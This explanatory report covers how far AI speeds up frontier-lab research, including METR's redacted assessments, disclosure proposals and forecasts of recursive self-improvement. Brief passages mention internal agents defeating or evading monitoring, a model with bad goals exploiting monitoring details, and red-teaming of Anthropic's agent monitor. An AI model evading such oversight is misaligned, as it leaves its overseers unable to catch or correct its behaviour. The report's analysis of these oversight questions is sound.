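METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, but acknowledges that it had limits. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether another started and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had supplied, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

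METR also needs the companies to invite it back. It acknowledges that this affected how hard it pushed against redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It tried not to encourage comparisons between companies, so readers can't use the report to work out which lab relies most on its agents or supervises them worst.

These limits give little reason to doubt the main finding, because it was unflattering to the companies and they had no right to approve the public report. The limits matter more for what METR left out. The report also covers only one month, before Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra came out.

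### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR has looked more closely at Anthropic than at any other lab, under terms that changed during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

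METR's staff had much better access for their autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that they still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

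METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under the agreement, METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

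METR also read the private version of a report that Anthropic had published, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

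The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 times and wouldn't have known that Anthropic considered a doubling plausible. A lab can mislead people about how close it is to a threshold without publishing any false numbers, and in this case it took an outsider with the private text to notice.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's review of the February report had criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility of a large speed-up before AI research was fully automated. By the autumn, METR thought such a speed-up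 was under way.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn work, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR model access and tokens. METR can hardly evaluate unreleased models without access, so the realistic alternative to this arrangement is an evaluator with a legal right to access.

### What labs could report

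Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what developers should disclose about the models they use in-house. Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, making training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. This is more useful than a rule covering only internal models, because a lab could avoid that rule by selling access to the same model.

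Their proposals cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The table lists the ones that bear most directly on recursive training.

| What a lab would report | What outsiders would learn | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an internal model is a variant of a public one | Whether the public has the same model or a smaller copy, and which models shape their successors | Can reveal a new training run early |
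| Scores on benchmarks of AI research and software work | Sudden jumps in ability before a release | The tests are hard to run reliably, and the best models may be close to the maximum score |
| Share of the lab's internal computing for running models that goes to the models doing privileged tasks | How heavily the lab relies on those models | Reveals research strategy |
| How long agents work without human steering | How far a mistake could spread before someone notices | A long run isn't necessarily a useful one |
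| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How much control people keep over how the next model is made | A review can be careless |
| Safety measures, and attempts to defeat them | Whether monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent | Details could help someone evade it |
| Who has access, and which uses the lab forbids | Who benefits from a private lead, and whether agents may change weights or use chips unsupervised | Written rules may differ from practice |

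Labs would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. This would partly fix the problem with quarterly reports, because labs would report a big improvement without waiting for the next scheduled report.

Disclosing the first and third items would do the most to settle the dispute about whether labs keep their best models for research. If a lab disclosed that its research agents ran mainly on a model two generations ahead of its public one, outsiders wouldn't need to infer this from release dates. The example list omits the date when staff first got access to each model, which would be easy to report and would show the release gap directly.

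Chan and colleagues want indicators that would show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, whether one has begun, and whether people still have control. To judge how likely one is, they want to know how labs divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments, and chips for running AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu had to assume a figure for research computing, so real figures would allow much better estimates of the returns to research effort.

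Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI makes and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, to detect the start of an explosion. If AI's share rises while the rate of efficiency gains stays flat, models are doing more of the work without making progress faster. If both rise, the feedback loop may be getting stronger. However, a contribution is hard to define, and a lab that sets its own definition can raise or lower the share it reports.

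On control, they want labs to report incidents with internal agents, how the labs decide to use agents more widely, and where agents influence high-stakes research decisions. Such a rule could bring incidents like the wiki episode to light sooner.

### The case for secrecy

Some of the labs' reasons for secrecy are good. Charnock and colleagues accept that describing where models fit into training could reveal valuable methods. An attacker, or a model with bad goals, could use details of the monitoring to get around it. If a lab revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Anthropic redacts information for both commercial and safety reasons, since information that speeds up other developers reduces Anthropic's lead and makes AI progress faster overall.

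Charnock and colleagues reply that the public doesn't need the sensitive details. Labs could publish summaries, delay publishing facts that lose their value to rivals after a few months, and give the rest to auditors and regulators in confidence. Labs already do some of this. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. This gives outsiders important information about recursive training without showing rivals how to copy it.

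Other industries protect trade secrets from competitors while showing them to regulators. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit detailed trial plans and results before and during testing.

This reply works well for trade secrets and most security details. But secrecy can also weaken security, because outsiders find flaws that staff miss. Anthropic let David Rein of METR spend three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring its internal agents, and he discovered several new vulnerabilities that Anthropic could then fix.

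The reply is weaker on racing, since even a summary can alarm a competitor. A rival that hears Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research could decide to speed up without knowing how Anthropic did it. Confidential reporting avoids this, but then the public depends on a regulator or evaluator to warn it of problems. Charnock and colleagues also concede that they can't remove the risk to a lab's reputation if a regulator finds its practices worrying. That risk hardly justifies secrecy, because finding such practices is one of the main purposes of disclosure.

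Some people want to compel disclosure. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let legislators see the unredacted evidence without giving it to rivals. OpenAI wrote in September that governments should require it and other companies to track their progress publicly, and said it hoped to encourage "a norm of public disclosure". A requirement would help a lab that wants to be open, because its competitors would have to disclose the same things.

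### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what staff may tell an outside evaluator. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

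The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes briefing an evaluator could still pass on something that company policy forbids sharing, and a company could enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who criticise the company. Nobody outside can tell which happened without seeing the messages and the policy.

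METR learned much of what it knows about Anthropic from internal data and roughly fifteen interviews, and interviews are useful only if employees feel free to give unwelcome answers. If people at OpenAI now think that talking to METR could get them fired, they will probably say less, even if OpenAI had a good reason to fire the three employees.

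## Why do outside observers disagree about how close it is?

More access would narrow the disagreement about recursive self-improvement (RSI) but probably wouldn't end it. METR's staff read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from their autumn assessment. METR reports that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. People who have seen only the published part have even more room to disagree.

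### What counts as self-improvement

Some disagreements about timing are about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, argues that automated AI research is unlikely to arrive in one recognisable event and, in an important sense, is already happening. Most progress at a lab comes from small gains in training data, model design and infrastructure. Staff find these largely by writing and testing software, which models can increasingly do. Someone waiting for the day AI takes over research could therefore miss most of the change. A frontier-lab researcher made a similar point to Field and colleagues, complaining of an "all or nothing view" in which somebody one day tries self-improvement and gets it working.

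Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, applies a stricter test. He was about to join OpenAI when he spoke to Der Spiegel in June 2026. Yang thinks a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks by itself (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Today people still decide which part of the code a model should improve. The share of a lab's code that models write hardly matters by this test.

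The trouble starts when someone takes a date for the broad definition and uses it as a date for the strict one.

Even people who sign the same paper can disagree widely. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Schlak in July that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five. He also co-wrote the September paper by Chan and colleagues, which says some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, the end of his two-year window. The two forecasts are consistent if automating such projects falls well short of self-improvement, or if Clune doubts the extrapolations.

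Jack Clark of Anthropic, another author, gave a 60% probability to AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clune's odds work out to about 5% a year at first and 18% a year after that, which would make his probability less than 20% by the same date. Different wording may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Clune has a financial reason to sound optimistic, since he co-founded a startup that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. Clark's company has a financial reason too, so money alone doesn't explain the gap.

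### Lab researchers and academics

In their 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues asked whether the path to automating AI research was already fairly clear or whether large obstacles remained. Most of the seven participants then working at frontier labs saw a clear path and thought incremental improvements would be enough. The nine academics held a wider range of views, and several saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. The four former lab researchers gave mixed answers. The five people from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly expected major obstacles.

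The 25 disagree about how hard it would be for AI to recursively improve itself, and only two clearly dismissed the idea. Their views don't follow affiliation perfectly. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, at least seven of them from people outside academia. One professor, much like the lab researchers, expected AI to search automatically through the many decisions that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

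Lab researchers tend to attribute the divide to experience. One said that people inside the labs remember what models were like two and four years earlier, and the objections people raised then, which "just turned out to be false". Lab staff also use new models before anyone else. This experience deserves some weight, especially on how fast models improve at coding. It is weaker evidence about obstacles that nobody has reached yet, because the failure of old objections doesn't refute a new one.

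But lab staff might be more confident even if they had seen nothing that outsiders haven't. Participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. Sceptics added that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics face the opposite pressure. Decades of failed promises have made the field wary, and peer review rewards criticism. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some academics may therefore keep quiet about a possibility they take seriously, while others said they had barely thought about it.

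People who change jobs could help separate these explanations. If experience matters most, researchers should become more confident after they join a lab, but if self-selection matters most, they should have been confident already. The mixed views of the four former lab researchers fit self-selection slightly better, since people who doubt the mission may be more likely to leave, but four people are too few to settle the question. Yang was joining OpenAI despite his doubts. Asking him again after a year could show whether his views had changed, though being paid by OpenAI could also have influenced them.

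METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of whether access to a lab's data explains the disagreement. In METR's spring survey of 349 technical workers, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group did. METR's best guess is that its staff know how badly people judge such gains. Yet after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Brinsa. Their estimate was close to Anthropic's own private one, even though METR discounts this kind of claim, which suggests that access explains a good part of the disagreement. But METR's staff aren't typical outsiders, and Bot Mutiny reports that they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

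Field and colleagues also heard that scepticism is widespread in China and parts of Europe. A professor in China said that companies there care about applications and that people think an intelligence explosion is years away. Culture could explain this, since researchers in Beijing and Berlin read the same papers as those in California, but so could their having less access to the labs' internal models.

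These interviews are more than a year old. Since then, academics including Andrew Barto, Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song have joined Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in writing the paper by Chan and colleagues. The author list shows that several prominent academics now take the possibility as seriously as the labs do, but it doesn't show what most academics think, because the authors chose to take part.

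### What METR's trials measured

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial most often cited as evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

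The developers took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, they had expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, as *IACDM* (2026) recounts.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown, and the slowdown held up across their analyses, so it was probably real for those developers and tools. It was never a good guide to a frontier lab, where staff have more practice with AI and less often work on code they have known for years. One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, had kept some tasks out of the trial because they were too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new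 projects, where AI might have helped more, and warned that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake. The models in the trial are now far out of date, but it still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results alongside the original one. A negative number means AI saved time.

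| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR doesn't trust the results of its second trial, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, at least not for $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the trial found, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

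The experiment became unreliable largely because developers had come to like the tools so much. That is some evidence that the tools had improved, but the first trial gave people reason to doubt developers' opinions of them. METR has suggested running shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving all developers the same tasks instead of letting them choose their own.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but their results are less credible. In METR's spring survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The original trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, though among different people. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident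 that both had overstated the gain.

### From passing tests to faster progress

A model can do well on a benchmark without writing code that developers would accept. Parker Whitfill and colleagues studied this in a METR (2026) report on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source projects and automatic tests check their fixes. Four developers who maintain three of these projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after the researchers allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

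In an earlier study of 18 tasks, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that lacked adequate tests, was wrongly formatted or was of poor quality. Neither study shows a permanent limit, because the agents dated from 2025 or earlier, and those in the larger study had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which a human contributor would have.

Suppose an engineer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours. A model passes the tests on six of them, but only three of the six are good enough to use. If she spends an hour reviewing each of the six, then does the three she rejected and the four the model failed herself, she needs 34 hours instead of 40. The model scored 60% and saved her 15% of her time. If she can repair each rejected attempt in two hours instead of starting again, she needs 28 hours and saves 30%. The time saved depends heavily on how quickly she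 can check and correct the model's work, which the score doesn't measure.

Mistakes that get through can also take up other people's time. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A frontier lab may handle these problems better than an ordinary company, but its extra code may still have to wait for chips to run on.

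Two tests of how well AI speeds up training can give quite different impressions. Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's sample training code about 52 times as fast. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. Contributors had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, The Decoder reports. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% took a person 16 hours and cost $2,500. It gave six models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay for about a 4% improvement at the human rate. The models made only small contributions.

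People who expect rapid automation can cite Anthropic's test, and sceptics can cite METR's. A lab's real training code has had years of expert attention, so the speedrun is probably the better comparison for improving existing code. It's less relevant to new methods, where nobody has found the easy improvements yet.

METR's autumn assessment avoids many of these problems, but a short summary can make it sound broader than it is. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but it thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

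### How far to trust the labs' figures

Labs' claims can be wrong in either direction. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 among its staff estimated speed-ups with a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected that these figures were inflated, in a thread that the LessWrong user wunan reposted. One likely reason, based on METR's survey, is that a researcher can truthfully report a huge speed-up on something that adds little to her project, such as an interactive dashboard.

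Anthropic's public risk report in August made the speed-up seem smaller than the private version did. METR also judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. A lab has reason to make its progress sound fast when it wants to impress investors, and slower when it reports on whether its models have reached a danger threshold. So an outsider can't correct for bias just by lowering every figure. It makes more sense to ask what the lab would gain from each claim and whether anyone else has seen the data.

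METR recommends that labs survey staff about how much more valuable their work has become, instead of how much faster they do it. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge this better than the people doing the work. These changes would make the surveys more informative, but the results would still rely on opinion.

### Is research taste one more skill?

People who expect full RSI soon usually expect models to acquire research taste, just as they have acquired other skills. Anthropic argues this, and Schlak reports that Clune makes a similar argument from image generation. AI-made pictures were poor before 2016, and a few years later they looked startlingly real. Clune thinks self-improving AI is now where image generation was a decade ago, and that solutions to every obstacle already exist but need refinement.

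Sceptics reply that research taste is unusually hard to practise. A model can try a million mathematics problems and learn from the answers, but a new research direction may take months to succeed or fail. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, and the best ideas are unusual. Image generation has less of this problem, because anyone can see at once whether a picture looks real.

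Fifteen of the 25 participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the main problem was verification. Models can already produce plenty of ideas, but they also need to discard the bad ones. Yang agrees. If a model can't tell whether its new version is better than the old one, the loop may stop after a single round.

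Anthropic's next-step test suggests that models can do some of this checking, at least when a researcher has gone wrong. One industry researcher told Field and colleagues that it would be more convincing if models got better at judging ideas in an area whose papers they hadn't trained on.

Other participants also named milestones, one of which has been partly met. In 2025, a nonprofit researcher said it would be a meaningful sign if an AI system could train a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human intervention. ZGCM-1 is that size, but people still set its objectives and directed its design, so it is stronger evidence that AI can carry out research than that AI can choose what to research.

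The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a broader reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected its effects to spread over decades. They have since studied whether agents are reliable, and helped write *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), which Chan and colleagues cite on the weaknesses of today's systems.

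Reliability matters a lot in research because a long project involves many decisions. An agent that gets each decision right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. Its chances improve if it notices and corrects its mistakes, but that depends on how well it can check its work. This gives sceptics a good explanation of why models can achieve remarkable things and still need human help.

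The comparison with electricity is less persuasive for frontier labs. New technology usually spreads slowly because organisations have to change their equipment, habits and rules, but Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview after a 24-hour check. Automation could therefore move quickly at a few labs and slowly nearly everywhere else.

Like Anthropic, Hyperdimensional argues that models could speed up research a great deal even if people kept supplying the ideas. People would still disagree about which projects get the chips, and settling those disagreements seems much harder to automate than coding. Dario Amodei says a lab's efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The essay considers cases in which automation raises that to 4.8-fold, eightfold or, at the extreme, 40-fold.

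These possibilities are closer together than they look, because the gains compound. A lab that worked twice as fast would improve fourfold in six months instead of a year, and 16-fold in a year. An eightfold improvement in a year therefore means working only 1.5 times as fast, and even 40-fold means about 2.7 times. If taste remains a human skill, progress could still go two or three times as fast as it would without AI, which would be a very large change but far short of compressing years into months.

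### Extending the trend

Chan and colleagues reach their mid-2028 estimate by extrapolating the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The time horizon used to double about every seven months, but they say it has doubled about every three months since 2024.

The answer depends heavily on which doubling rate one uses. Suppose a model could handle an eight-hour task in September 2026. At the faster rate, that task length would double seven times over the next 21 months, reaching 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. At the older rate, it would double only three times and reach 64 hours, or eight working days.

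*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, found similarly fast growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. But its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the labs' computing budgets. A lab can increase its spending on a method tenfold while that spending is small, but once the method takes half the budget, spending on it can at most double unless the whole budget grows. The author still thought AGI was likely within about three years, so both sides of this disagreement expect rapid progress.

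Observers also disagree about how much a trend in software tasks shows about other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT FutureTech, tested models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from many occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who did those jobs. Performance was high and improving rapidly, but the gains were gradual and broad. They found little sign of the sudden surges on narrow sets of tasks that they associate with METR's work.

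That is a good reason not to apply a three-month doubling time to every job, but it doesn't refute METR's trend, because labs put special effort into coding and software gives them quick feedback. Even in AI research, a time horizon of several months would mean that a model fails half of its months-long projects. A lab might tolerate that if it can run ten attempts and recognise the best one, but otherwise the failures could be very expensive.

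### One forecast for 2028 and another for 2050

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a poll it took in April and May. The institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

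A gap of about 20 years from the estimate in Chan and colleagues looks like a flat contradiction, but the two concern different events:

| | Chan and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Months-long AI research projects | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Completing the project | Outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile |
| Method | Extending a recent trend | Asking people for their judgement |
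| Date | Mid-2028 | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century |

A forecast for every occupation can give a much later date than a forecast for AI research without contradicting it. If AI mastered AI research in 2028 and the last few occupations in 2050, both forecasts would be right. Some jobs may take AI longer to master because they depend on private information, personal trust or results that take years to appear.

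The forecasts are still hard to reconcile with a fast intelligence explosion. If automated research quickly produced AI that was better than people at nearly everything, the last occupation would be automated soon after 2028. The median panellist therefore presumably doubts either that AI research will be automated so soon or that everything else would quickly follow. The published medians don't show which. The panel answered before Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and METR's autumn assessment came out, and some members may since have shifted to earlier dates.

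### What would reduce each disagreement

| Disagreement | Observation that would reduce it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether self-improvement has already begun | Labs regularly report both the share of research tasks that models do and the decisions that people still make. |
| Whether lab researchers know more or simply believe more | Someone interviews the same researchers before and after they join or leave a lab. |
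| Whether AI makes skilled people faster | A lab runs a short, well-paid trial in which staff do fixed tasks with and without current models. |
| Whether more output means faster progress | Outsiders see how quickly models improve for a given amount of computing, before and after staff get a stronger model. |
| Whether models can acquire research taste | A lab follows both the model's and its researchers' choices of project to the end, in a field new to the model, and compares the results. |
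| Whether the recent trend will last | Time horizons keep doubling every three months through 2027, including at success rates well above half. |
| Whether automated AI research would soon lead to everything else | After models complete months-long research projects unaided, other occupations either follow within a year or two or lag far behind. |
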